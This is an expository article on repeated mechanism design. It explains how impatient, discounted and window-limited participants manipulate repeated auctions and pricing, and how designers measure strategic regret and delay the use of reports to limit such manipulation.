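# Impatient and window-limited agents in repeated mechanisms

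## How a report today changes the rules tomorrow

A repeated mechanism is a set of rules for setting prices or sharing out goods that an organiser runs many times, often with the same participants. Examples include advertising exchanges, online shops and the schedulers of shared computing clusters. When the organiser learns from earlier runs, participants have a reason to change their behaviour now to get better terms later. The strength of that reason depends on how far ahead they look. An impatient participant gives later runs less weight than the present one, and a window-limited participant ignores everything after a certain point. Designers have to make an assumption about how far ahead participants look, and a design that works under one assumption can fail under another.

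### Reports and truthfulness in a single round

*Popular information* (2007), the Nobel Prize's lay account of the field, defines a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-specified rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave this standard definition in 1960. The participants are called agents, and whoever writes the rule is the designer. Each agent knows something the designer does not, typically a private value, which is the most the agent would pay for an item. An agent who gets the item earns that value minus the price.

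A report is the agent's message about that value, and it is truthful if it matches the value. Bids are reports, and decisions to buy are in effect reports too. An agent who accepts a posted price exactly when the value is at least that high is reporting truthfully, and one who turns down a price below the value is under-reporting. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) gives a formal basis for treating the two alike. It proves that, for a single buyer whose value never changes, a seller can replace a mechanism where the buyer states the value with one where the seller only observes the buyer's choices, or the reverse, and lose no revenue. The seller must be free to offer a menu of quantities and prices, not just a single price.

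Agents often have reason to misreport even when they will never meet again. Suppose the owner of a piano and a possible buyer each name a price, and they trade halfway between the two whenever the buyer's price is higher. If the owner asks slightly more than the piano is worth to her, she loses only the sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the others. The buyer has a similar reason to name slightly less than it is worth to him. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, even the best equilibrium produces a sale only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer than to the owner, so some trades that would benefit both don't happen.

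The best-known rule that avoids this is the second-price auction. In the usual sealed-bid auction, winners pay their own bids, so bidders "shade", offering less than the item is worth to them, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* recounts. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed charging the winner the second-highest bid instead. If a bidder values the item at 0.8 and the best rival bid is 0.6, any bid above 0.6 wins at a price of 0.6, so bidding 0.8 earns 0.2 and no other bid earns more. If the best rival bid is 0.9, winning would mean a loss of 0.1, which a bid of 0.8 avoids. An agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other bidders do. Brown University's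 *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) gives the general proof along these lines.

Designers cannot always achieve a property this strong. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) uses a weaker one, under which telling the truth is an agent's best response if everyone else is truthful.

### Commitment and equilibrium

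When a mechanism runs more than once, it matters whether the designer can make binding promises. A designer with commitment announces the whole rule at the start, including how today's reports will affect tomorrow's terms, and then sticks to it. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) assumes that the seller has this commitment and publishes the pricing algorithm before the first sale. The buyer studies the algorithm and picks the strategy that earns the most against it.

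Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, drop the assumption and let the seller choose each price in light of what the buyer has done so far. This flexibility hurts the seller, because the buyer knows that any sign of a low value will tempt the seller to charge less. The earlier research they review mostly predicts revenue well below what the seller would earn by fixing one price and never learning. In one equilibrium from that research, where buyers are patient and some values are close to zero, the seller offers the item free every day.

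The usual way to predict behaviour in these games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two requirements. First, players update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, considering who would have acted in the way they just saw. Second, at every point in the game, each player's plan for the rest of it must be the best available given those beliefs and the others' strategies. The second requirement rules out empty threats, so a buyer cannot sway the seller by threatening to refuse an offer that the buyer would actually accept.

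Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, use the same term for a less demanding condition, which is that no agent can raise its total discounted payoff by changing only its own strategy. Either kind of equilibrium is a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, because honesty is only a best reply to what each agent expects the others to do. It also leaves open how agents would reach it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that proving that agents learn to reach an equilibrium is a stronger result than their own proof that one exists.

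### The direct effect and the delayed effect

Each run of the mechanism is a round, and the rule that applies within a round is the stage mechanism. When the mechanism is repeated, the designer can remember earlier rounds. A shop remembers which prices a customer accepted. An auctioneer adjusts the reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), work on raising revenue in repeated auctions has mainly focused on algorithms that do this. A planner with a limited budget keeps a shadow price, an internal charge for using the resource, and raises it as the budget runs down.

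A misreport then has two effects, which Dai and colleagues call its direct and indirect impact. The direct impact is on who gets the item in the current round and what they pay. The indirect impact comes in later rounds, through the memory the misreport has altered. Dai and colleagues trace this indirect impact for a planner with a budget. The misreport changes who receives the resource, and since agents use up different amounts of budget, it also changes how much is left. That moves the shadow price, which affects every later allocation and payment. An agent who holds back for a round can make the budget look less strained than it is and face lower charges afterwards. Charging winners second-price-style payments addresses only the direct impact, and Dai and colleagues found that adding such payments to a standard allocation algorithm still left it open to manipulation.

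A mechanism that is truthful in one round may not be truthful over many. In a second-price auction, as *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) notes, bidding one's value remains a dominant strategy even when the auctioneer has set the reserve inaccurately, because a bidder cannot change a reserve that is already in place. But bidders can influence next week's reserve if the auctioneer sets it from this week's bids. Huh and Kandasamy give a similar example in which the seller picks a hidden price, buyers state their values, and everyone whose stated value exceeds the price buys at that price. Nobody gains by lying in a single round, but if the seller bases each new price on earlier reports, buyers may gain by understating their values early on, missing a few purchases so that the seller concludes the price is too high.

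The delayed effect can also push reports up. Amin and colleagues describe a seller who charges the maximum price of 1 in some round and promises free goods in every later round to a buyer who pays it. A buyer who values the good at 0.8 would lose 0.2 on that purchase but might still make it to get the free goods.

The delayed effect disappears if later terms do not depend on the agent's earlier reports. This happens when every round brings a new buyer, or when the seller draws prices at random without regard to the past. Against random prices, even a far-sighted buyer accepts and refuses honestly, and the seller soon has a good estimate of what the buyer will pay. But the buyer is honest only because the seller will not use those answers to set later prices.

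Economists knew a version of this problem long before pricing algorithms existed. A regulator who raises a firm's target after a good year gives the firm a reason to avoid good years. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and the literature on it goes back to around 1980.

### A buyer, two units and a price cut

A small example shows both effects. A buyer values each of two units at 0.8. The seller offers one unit per round and announces the pricing rule beforehand. The first unit costs 0.6. The second costs 0.6 if the buyer took the first, and 0.3 if the buyer refused it.

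| Buyer's choice | Payoff in round 1 | Payoff in round 2 | Buyer's total | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Refuse, then accept | 0 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A buyer who counts only the current round accepts, because accepting yields 0.2 and refusing yields nothing. Another buyer with the same value, facing the same rule, counts both rounds and refuses, because refusing yields 0.5 in total and accepting yields 0.4. The direct effect of refusing is a loss of 0.2, and the delayed effect is a gain of 0.3, the size of the price cut.

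Refusing makes the buyer 0.1 better off and the seller 0.9 worse off. The remaining 0.8 is the lost value of the first unit, which went unsold even though the buyer wanted it. Manipulation of this kind wastes goods as well as shifting money from one side to the other. The seller could have prevented it here by reducing the price less. At a second price of 0.4, the buyer is indifferent between the two plans, and at any higher price the buyer accepts from the start.

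The seller also learns less from a refusal than it might think. Under the original rule, a buyer with value v who plans over both rounds refuses in the first round whenever v − 0.3 exceeds 2(v − 0.6), which happens when v is below 0.9. A one-round buyer refuses only when v is below 0.6. Because the seller cannot tell which kind of buyer it faces, it can conclude from a refusal only that the buyer's value is below 0.9.

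Patel and colleagues study this mixture in a two-round model where the seller cannot commit. They prove that, under a mild condition on the spread of values, adding a small share of naive buyers, who never scheme, to a population of planners lowers the seller's revenue. The naive buyers make refusals more believable, since a refusal might now be honest, so the planners refuse more.

### Strategic regret

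To compare designs, researchers in the theory of learning algorithms usually measure the designer's loss by regret, which is the revenue the best single price in hindsight would have earned over all rounds minus the revenue the seller actually earned. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

That measure can be badly misleading against a buyer who plans ahead. If the example runs for 100 rounds, the seller asks 0.6 until the first refusal and 0.3 ever after. The buyer, whose value is still 0.8, refuses once and then buys 99 units at 0.3, for a total payoff of 49.5, compared with 20 from accepting throughout. The seller takes in 29.7. Suppose the buyer's policy was to refuse anything above 0.3. The best fixed price in hindsight is then 0.3, which would have brought in 30, so the seller's regret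 is only 0.3 over the whole game. A truthful buyer would have paid 0.8 every round, or 80 in all, but the regret is measured against the low demand that the buyer has taught the seller to expect.

Amin and colleagues make the point in general form. If a buyer accepts only prices below some tiny amount, any no-regret algorithm will come to charge less than that amount on nearly all rounds, and the better the algorithm is by the usual measure, the sooner it gets there. They propose strategic regret instead, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. If p* is that best price and T the number of rounds, then

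strategic regret = T × p* × (probability that the value is at least p*) − revenue received.

When the buyer's value is a constant v, the best price is v, so the formula simplifies to T × v minus the payments, which is the form Zuo uses. In the 100-round example, this gives 80 − 29.7 = 50.3.

Amin and colleagues show that policy regret, a refinement of regret that allows for an opponent who reacts to the algorithm, does not solve this problem. A buyer who sticks to one low cut-off whatever the seller does is not reacting to the algorithm, so policy regret equals ordinary regret. The benchmark has to come from the buyer's true value, which the buyer's behaviour may not reveal.

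Later authors have kept the idea but changed the benchmark. In *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025), strategic regret is the seller's loss in the worst Nash equilibrium the buyers might play. The benchmark in *Learning to Lead* (2025) is the most a designer could earn from an agent who maximises only the current round's payoff. Dai and colleagues measure welfare rather than revenue, and compare it with the best allocation someone could have chosen knowing every true value and every resource cost in advance. This benchmark is harder to match than any fixed policy, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable.

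Strategic regret also includes losses that don't come from lying. A seller who starts out ignorant of v and posts one price per round will lose something even to an honest buyer, by trying prices that turn out too high or too low. That loss grows extremely slowly with the number of rounds. The loss from manipulation can be far larger, and its size depends on the buyer's foresight. Amin and colleagues proved that if the buyer gives all T rounds equal weight, then for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the seller's strategic regret is at least T/12.

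## Five ways for an agent to weigh future rounds

A buyer who gives all T rounds equal weight is at one extreme of patience, and a buyer who looks only at today's price is at the other. Researchers in several fields have modelled the cases in between, often separately and under overlapping names, but one formula covers them all. It comes from the theory of active systems, a branch of control theory that V.N. Burkov founded in Moscow in 1969 and that grew up largely apart from Western mechanism design. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, surveys both traditions and writes the objective of a participant deciding in round τ as

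W(τ) = Σ δ^t(τ) w^t, summed from t = τ to the last round T.

The payoff in round t is w^t, and δ^t(τ) is the weight the participant puts on that payoff when deciding in round τ. The superscript t labels a round and is not a power. Novikov calls the full set of weights a distribution of farsightedness. Each model of foresight is a choice of these weights:

- A one-round agent puts weight 1 on the current round and 0 on every later round.
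- A discounted agent puts weight γ^(t−τ) on round t, this time a true power. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each further round of delay multiplies a payoff by γ.
- A fixed-window agent works in windows, which are blocks of consecutive rounds. It puts weight 1 on each round up to the end of the current window and 0 on everything after.
- A moving-window agent puts weight 1 on the current round and the next k rounds, so the end point moves forward as time passes.
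- A full-horizon agent puts weight 1 on every round to the end of the game.

An agent can combine these weightings. For example, a fixed-window agent may also discount inside the window, with weight γ^(t−τ) until the window closes and 0 afterward. Dai and colleagues use this kind of agent as a step in a proof, but the agents in their model discount future rounds and look past the window's end.

Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's decisions. The weights γ^t and γ^(t−τ) therefore describe the same agent.

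### The same agents in round 15 and round 20

Suppose a long game has windows of 20 rounds, γ is 0.9, and the moving-window agent looks five rounds ahead. In round 15 the agents weigh three later rounds as follows.

| Agent, deciding in round 15 | Round 16 | Round 20 | Round 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Fixed-window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-window, discounting inside | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0 |
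| Moving-window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full-horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five rounds later, the same agents look the same distances ahead.

| Agent, deciding in round 20 | Round 21 | Round 25 | Round 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Fixed-window | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-window, discounting inside | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving-window | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full-horizon | 1 | 1 | 1 |

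In round 15, the fixed-window and moving-window agents have identical weights. By round 20, the fixed-window agent cares only about the current round, while the moving-window agent still looks five rounds ahead. In round 21, a new window opens and the fixed-window agent cares about 20 rounds. Unlike the other agents, it has patience that depends on the designer's schedule.

Novikov calls the number of future rounds with positive weight the degree of farsightedness. For the fixed-window agent, it falls from 5 in round 15 to 0 in round 20, and for the moving-window agent it stays at 5. The count is much less informative about a discounted agent, who puts some weight, however small, on every remaining round. Novikov also defines a decision horizon, the number of rounds a participant makes decisions for. This can be smaller than the number of rounds the participant cares about, as when a firm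 cares about the whole year but sets its bids one week at a time.

### How much patience a manipulation needs

In the two-unit price example, where a refusal cuts the second price from 0.6 to 0.3, accepting both units is worth 0.2 + 0.2γ to a discounted buyer and refusing first is worth 0.5γ. Refusing is better when

0.5γ > 0.2 + 0.2γ, that is, when γ > 2/3.

A discounting buyer refuses only if the discounted later gain exceeds the immediate loss. At γ = 0.9, refusing yields 0.45 and accepting yields 0.38, so the buyer refuses. At γ = 0.5, refusing yields 0.25 and accepting yields 0.30, so the buyer accepts. A full-horizon buyer refuses, as does a moving-window buyer who looks at least one round ahead. A fixed-window buyer refuses if both rounds fall in the same window and accepts if a new window starts between them.

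For longer games it helps to have one number for a discounted agent's patience. Amin and colleagues add up the buyer's weights, write the sum as T_γ, and call it the buyer's horizon, by analogy with the seller's T rounds. When the rounds never end,

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

The effective horizon T_γ is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In a 20-round game, it is 8.8 for γ = 0.9. If no round can be worth more than 1 to the agent, all the rounds after the current one are together worth at most T_γ − 1 to it. A designer can therefore rule out any scheme that requires the agent to sacrifice more than that in the current round.

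With γ = 0.9, the rounds after the first ten still carry 35% of the total weight, so T_γ is not a cut-off. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses a stricter measure, the number of rounds it takes to cover half of the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). This is about 7 rounds for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.95 it is about 14, compared with a T_γ of 20, and Hutter says such an agent will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 rounds ahead. Anyone comparing "horizons" across papers should check which measure each paper uses.

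### What γ stands for

The same γ can represent quite different facts about an agent, and they don't all suit the same settings.

The most familiar way is time preference, where money now is worth more than money later because of interest or inflation. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) points out that inflation affects buyer and seller equally. If discounting reflects time preference, the designer should therefore discount too, but many of these models pair an impatient agent with a fully patient designer. Interest also implies an implausibly long horizon when rounds are frequent. For an advertiser who bids 1,000 times a day and faces an interest rate of 5% a year, T_γ is about seven million rounds, or 20 years of bidding. Interest can explain discounting in a yearly procurement contract, where the same rate gives a γ of about 0.95, but it cannot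 justify a γ of 0.9 per auction on an advertising exchange.

Amin and colleagues, who had advertising exchanges in mind, rely instead on values that decay. Advertisers like to reach people who have just looked at their products, and the value of doing so fades fast. An advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the release. This is a good reason for a buyer to be less patient than the seller, but it doesn't quite match the formula, which multiplies the buyer's whole surplus, value minus price, by the discount factor. If only the value decays, a price of 0.3 next round still costs the buyer 0.3. In the two-unit example, the second unit would then be worth 0.8γ, and the buyer would refuse whenever γ exceeds 5/8 instead of 2/3. The threshold falls because a buyer who accepted the first unit might no longer want the second at 0.6, which makes accepting less attractive.

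The discount factor γ can be read as a survival probability. Suppose an agent who is present in this round will be present in the next with probability γ. It will then be present k rounds from now with probability γ^k, so its expected total payoff is exactly the discounted sum, and T_γ is the expected number of rounds it plays, counting the current one. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) correctly gives the probability of leaving after each round as 1−γ.

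Two papers misstate the probability that motivates the discount factor, though their formulas for the agent's payoff don't contain the error. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, which is about a leader who learns from a follower's responses, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) write that the agent leaves with probability γ, but γ should be the probability that it stays. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves with probability γ would last 1.1 rounds on average instead of 10. Vanunts and Drutsa describe the weight on round t as the probability that the auctions last exactly t rounds, when it should be the probability that they last at least t rounds. Weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so they can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes.

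The survival interpretation suits platforms with a steady turnover of participants. It can also explain why the designer is more patient than the agent. In Haghtalab and colleagues' account, someone from the same population replaces each agent who leaves, so the designer's problem continues after the agent's has ended. If instead the whole relationship might end, both sides have reason to discount. When every participant stays for a single round, γ is 0. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, give this as one interpretation of their one-round agent, using the example of a research group where each researcher stays for one period.

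Dai and colleagues offer three reasons for impatience: bounded rationality, uncertainty about future rounds, and limited planning horizons. Only uncertainty leads naturally to geometric weights, and only if the risk of leaving is the same in every round. Someone who plans only a week ahead is closer to a window agent, and for them γ is at best a convenient approximation.

An agent may also act like a one-round agent without being impatient. Patel and colleagues note that buyers differ in how aware they are that sellers track their data, and in how well they can optimise over time. A buyer who doesn't know that refusals affect later prices will accept any price below the value, however much the buyer cares about next month. A designer who relies on such buyers depends on their ignorance, which could end as soon as someone explains the pricing rule to them.

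### When an agent changes its plans

An agent is time-consistent if, when a later round arrives, it still wants to do what it had planned for that round. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if weights depend only on how far away a payoff is, geometric weights are the only time-consistent ones. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to weights of any form, showing that an agent is time-consistent if and only if the weights it uses at each later round are proportional to those it originally gave the remaining rounds.

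Suppose an agent must choose between one payoff in round 30 and a larger one in round 31. For given payoffs, the choice depends only on the ratio of the two rounds' weights. If that ratio changes as the rounds approach, the agent will rank some pairs of payoffs one way today and the other way later. A discounted agent always gives round 31 γ times the weight of round 30, and a full-horizon agent always weights the two rounds equally, so neither agent's ranking changes.

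Non-geometric weights can be time-consistent if they are tied to calendar dates rather than to distance from the present. An advertiser whose values decline after a product launch is time-consistent, whatever the pattern of decline, as long as that pattern stays fixed to the launch date. Hutter gives the example of weights that fall roughly as the inverse square of the round number. An agent with these weights has an effective horizon that grows with its age, but it never goes back on a plan.

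A moving-window agent can earn nothing because it keeps revising its plan. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, restated here in prices, a buyer wants one unit, worth 1, and the price is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. Buying at once yields 1/2, while waiting one round yields 2/3, so a moving-window buyer who looks one round ahead plans to buy in the second round. In the second round, the window includes the third, where buying yields 3/4, so the buyer waits again. The same thing happens in every later round, so the buyer never buys.

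The other agents do better under the same rule. A discounted buyer with γ = 0.9 compares discounted payoffs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832 for the first four rounds, plans to buy in the third, and does so. A fixed-window buyer with a 20-round window buys in round 20 at a price of 1/21. A full-horizon buyer waits for the last round. If there is no last round, it too waits forever, a problem Hutter describes in a similar example. It waits because a later round is always better, not because it changes its mind.

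*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, where the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions. A moving-window buyer who predicted them correctly would not wait forever. If the buyer expects to wait again next round, waiting now yields nothing within its window, so it should buy at once. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent who knows its weights will shift always has a rational policy that accounts for its later actions. They find this policy by treating the agent's decisions at different times as the moves of different players.

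It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead are moving-window agents, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare among game-playing programs, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. A seller who lowers the price after every refusal, however, does reward delay. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from consistent weights, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

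Fixed-window agents keep to their plans within a window. They fail the test at the boundary, because rounds that had weight 0 now have weight 1. A fixed-window agent had no plan for those rounds, since it did not care what happened in them, but its earlier choices may have harmed it. In round 20, the last round of its window, it would give up a payoff of 1 in round 21 to gain 0.1 immediately, and it would regret this in round 21. A one-round agent is in this position in every round.

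### Windows and present bias

Economists know time inconsistency mainly through present bias, the tendency to give the present extra weight. In the standard quasi-hyperbolic model, the current round has weight 1 and a round k steps ahead has weight βγ^k, with β below 1. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* models consumers with hyperbolic weights, who have a motive to constrain their own future choices and can do so by holding an asset that takes one period to sell.

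Lattimore and Hutter report that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 once it is available today. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99 per day reproduce this switch. While both sums are in the future, β multiplies both and doesn't affect which is preferred. On day 30 it multiplies only the $110, which is then worth about $76.

A moving-window agent who looks 30 days ahead makes the opposite switch. On the first day the $110 is beyond its window, so it plans to take the $100. A day later the window includes both sums, and it changes to the $110. The agent switches because a later payoff has entered its window, whereas present bias makes an agent switch to the earlier payoff as it gets close. Novikov also attributes the moving-window agent's inconsistency to a new period entering the horizon, since the relative weights of the other periods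 do not change.

*Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (Islah and Light, 2025) also distinguishes its agents' inconsistency from present bias. Its agents forecast prices and other economic variables for only the next N periods. They still care about later periods, but they assume that those variables will stay constant from then on. This is a milder version of the moving window, and probably a more realistic one, since people who can't predict next year's prices rarely ignore next year altogether.

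A single geometric factor γ can represent impatience, but it never produces the switch between $110 and $100. A designer who expects such reversals also needs β, although Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that γ itself can represent present bias.

### "Myopic" and "farsighted" in the literature

Papers use the word "myopic" in conflicting ways. Zhang and Conitzer call an agent myopic if it cares only about immediate value. Amin and colleagues apply the word to a buyer who plans ahead but discounts the future enough to make long manipulations unprofitable. A guarantee for "myopic" buyers can therefore mean two very different things. Novikov uses "myopic" for a designer who looks less far ahead than the agent.

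| Source | Term used | Equivalent among the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Conitzer | myopic | One-round |
| Amin and colleagues | myopic | Discounted, with a small T_γ |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | non-myopic | Discounted |
| Dai and colleagues | myopic | One-round |
| Dai and colleagues | nearsighted | Fixed-window, discounting inside |
| Dai and colleagues | farsighted, γ-impatient | Discounted |
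| Patel and colleagues | naive | One-round |
| Patel and colleagues | sophisticated | Full-horizon over two rounds, discounted over endless rounds |
| Lattimore and Hutter | constant horizon | Moving-window |
| Lattimore and Hutter | fixed lifetime | Full-horizon, with a known last round |
| Islah and Light | N-bounded foresight | Moving-window, with constant forecasts beyond the window |

In research on present bias, "sophisticated" also describes people who correctly foresee their own changes of mind. Patel and colleagues' sophisticated buyers don't have such changes of mind, because their weights are time-consistent.

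## Discounted agents and delayed use of their reports

Amin and colleagues' lower bound of T/12 applies to a full-horizon buyer. Against a buyer who discounts, the seller can defend itself simply by waiting before it acts on what the buyer reveals. A buyer may give up a purchase today for a price cut next round, but a buyer with γ = 0.9 values the same cut 50 rounds from now at only about 0.005 of its undiscounted value.

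### How much an agent will give up

Suppose the agent's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and a report made in round t cannot influence the rules until round t + D. Take any plan in which the agent's action in round t has a payoff s below that of the best available action. Compare it with a second plan, in which the agent takes the best action in round t and afterwards does what it would have done under the first plan.

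1. In round t, the second plan earns s more.
2. In rounds t + 1 to t + D − 1, the two plans earn the same, because the rules are the same and so are the agent's actions.
3. From round t + D on, the rules may differ. At worst, the second plan earns 0 in every round and the first earns 1. Seen from round t, that difference is worth γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1−γ).

The first plan can be optimal only if s is at most γ^D/(1−γ). A discounted agent therefore always plays a near-best response, meaning an action that loses at most ε = γ^D/(1−γ) in the current round. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this bound by a comparison of this kind, and the bound holds whatever the agent wants and however elaborate its scheme.

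Papers count the delay slightly differently. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, count the m full rounds of waiting after a response. The first round the response can affect is then m + 1 rounds ahead, and their bound is γ^(m+1)/(1−γ).

In the earlier pricing example, suppose the cut from 0.6 to 0.3 takes effect only D rounds after the first refusal, and the rounds never end. For a buyer with value 0.8, refusing costs 0.2 and brings a later gain worth 0.3γ^D/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 and D = 1 the gain is 2.7, so the buyer refuses. At D = 26 it is 0.194, so the buyer accepts. A buyer with value 0.65 still refuses at D = 26, because refusing costs only 0.05. The longer delay therefore leaves only the lies that cost the buyer less than 0.194.

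### Choosing the delay

To hold the sacrifice to ε, the designer sets γ^D/(1−γ) ≤ ε and solves for D:

D ≥ ln(T_γ/ε) / ln(1/γ), where T_γ = 1/(1−γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is ln(1,000)/0.1054 = 65.6, so the designer must wait 66 rounds. With γ = 0.99, it is ln(10,000)/0.01005 = 916.4, or 917 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues use the simpler rule D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε), rounded up, which gives 70 and 922 rounds. This delay is never too short, because ln(1/γ) is always at least 1−γ.

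| γ | T_γ | Delay for ε = 0.1 | Delay for ε = 0.01 | Delay for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 66 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 917 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,206 | 11,508 | 13,809 |

The required delay grows quickly as agents become more patient, but only slowly as ε shrinks. At γ = 0.9, each halving of ε adds about 7 rounds, and the delay is only 153 rounds even when ε is one in a million.

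A delay that is too short guarantees nothing, because no agent can give up more than 1 in a round. The bound falls below 1 only when the delay is at least 22 rounds for γ = 0.9, or 459 rounds for γ = 0.99.

### Learning from old responses

Haghtalab and colleagues built a general method on this bound. They study Stackelberg games, in which a designer commits to an action and an agent sees it and responds. They imagine a third party, called an information screen, that passes each response to the designer only after D rounds. With this delay, the designer can treat a discounted agent as one who considers only the current round and makes mistakes that lower its payoff by at most ε. The designer's regret against the discounted agent is then at most the worst-case regret against agents who make such mistakes.

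This splits the design problem into finding a learning algorithm that tolerates small errors and finding a way to run it on old data. The designer doesn't need a third party if it commits to an algorithm that ignores recent responses. Different agents can take part in different rounds, as long as each discounts by γ.

The simplest way to run a learner on old data is to run D copies of it in parallel. The first copy handles rounds 1, D + 1, 2D + 1 and so on, and the second handles rounds 2, D + 2, 2D + 2 and so on. Each copy uses only the responses from its own rounds, so every response is D rounds old when a copy first acts on it. But each copy has to learn from scratch. If one learner's regret grows like √T, D copies with T/D rounds each have a total regret of about D × √(T/D) = √(DT). If one learner's regret grows like log T, the total for D copies is nearly D times as large.

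Batching is often less wasteful. The designer changes the plan only every B rounds, and within a batch can try several options or use the best one found so far. But a response at the end of a batch affects the rules in the very next round. Freezing the rules within a batch therefore prevents manipulation by an agent who looks no further than the end of the batch, but not by a discounted agent, who looks past it. Haghtalab and colleagues alternate two copies of the learner between batches, so that a full batch always separates a response from its use. This at most doubles the regret. Li and Lin instead use only the first relevant response in each block.

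Batching can help in security games, where a defender spreads limited protection over n targets and an attacker sees the allocation and picks one. An algorithm called Clinch uses each attack to set a minimum level of protection for the chosen target, because the best allocation must protect that target at least about as much as the current one does. Haghtalab and colleagues show that Clinch needs roughly n tests, while the best earlier method needed about n³.

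In the batched version, the defender tests a new allocation in the first round of each batch and plays the best known allocation for the rest. As the estimates improve, these waiting rounds add less regret. The terms in T and T_γ are added in the regret, whereas repeating each test for a whole batch would multiply T_γ by powers of log T.

### Small mistakes near a boundary

The harm from a near-best response depends on the designer's payoff. A buyer who gives up at most ε by refusing a price acts as an honest buyer would at some price within ε of it. If demand changes gradually with price, the seller misjudges revenue by at most a small multiple of ε. Haghtalab and colleagues call this a pointwise error.

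Strategic classification, where agents alter their features to get a better score from an algorithm, also has pointwise errors, but they are proportional to √ε, so the designer needs ε near 0.0001 to keep the error near 0.01. Such a small ε is practical because the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

In other games, the designer's payoff jumps when the agent switches from one response to another. Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites and posts the guard at site 1 with probability x and at site 2 otherwise. The attacker earns 1 − x from attacking site 1 and x from attacking site 2. The defender gets 0.5 + 0.5x after an attack on site 1 and 0.4(1 − x) after an attack on site 2.

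The defender would much rather see an attack on site 1, and wants as much protection there as possible without driving the attacker away. The best choice is x = 0.5, where the attacker is indifferent between the sites. The defender then gets 0.75 if the attacker picks site 1 and 0.2 if it picks site 2. At x = 0.499, switching to site 2 lowers the attacker's payoff by only 0.002. An attacker willing to sacrifice up to 0.01 might switch to mislead the defender, who would lose more than half the payoff. Making ε smaller doesn't help a defender who stays at x = 0.5, because the attacker loses nothing by switching at that point.

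The defender can fix this by stepping back from the boundary. At x = 0.49, the attacker would lose 0.02 by switching, more than this attacker will give up, and the defender gets 0.745. The defender gives up 0.005 to avoid a possible loss of 0.55. Haghtalab and colleagues' security algorithm does this by slightly lowering the protection of the target where the defender prefers to be attacked. Their algorithm for general finite games tests points around a candidate strategy to check that the strategy lies well inside the region where the agent gives the desired response. It drops the strategy if the agent later does something unexpected.

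Li and Lin study the same difficulty in persuasion, where the designer chooses what information to reveal. In their example, a platform sells access to a language model and privately assesses whether the model can handle a user's request. It recommends that the user either pay to continue or stop, but doesn't know how likely the user thinks success is. The platform's best scheme often leaves the user only just willing to follow the recommendation. If the platform's estimate of the user's belief is slightly wrong, the user may ignore the recommendation, and a scheme that is optimal for the estimate can do arbitrarily badly. Li and Lin therefore make each recommendation more convincing than it would need to be if the estimate were exact, which lowers the platform's payoff by an amount proportional to the error in the estimate.

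### The cost in four settings

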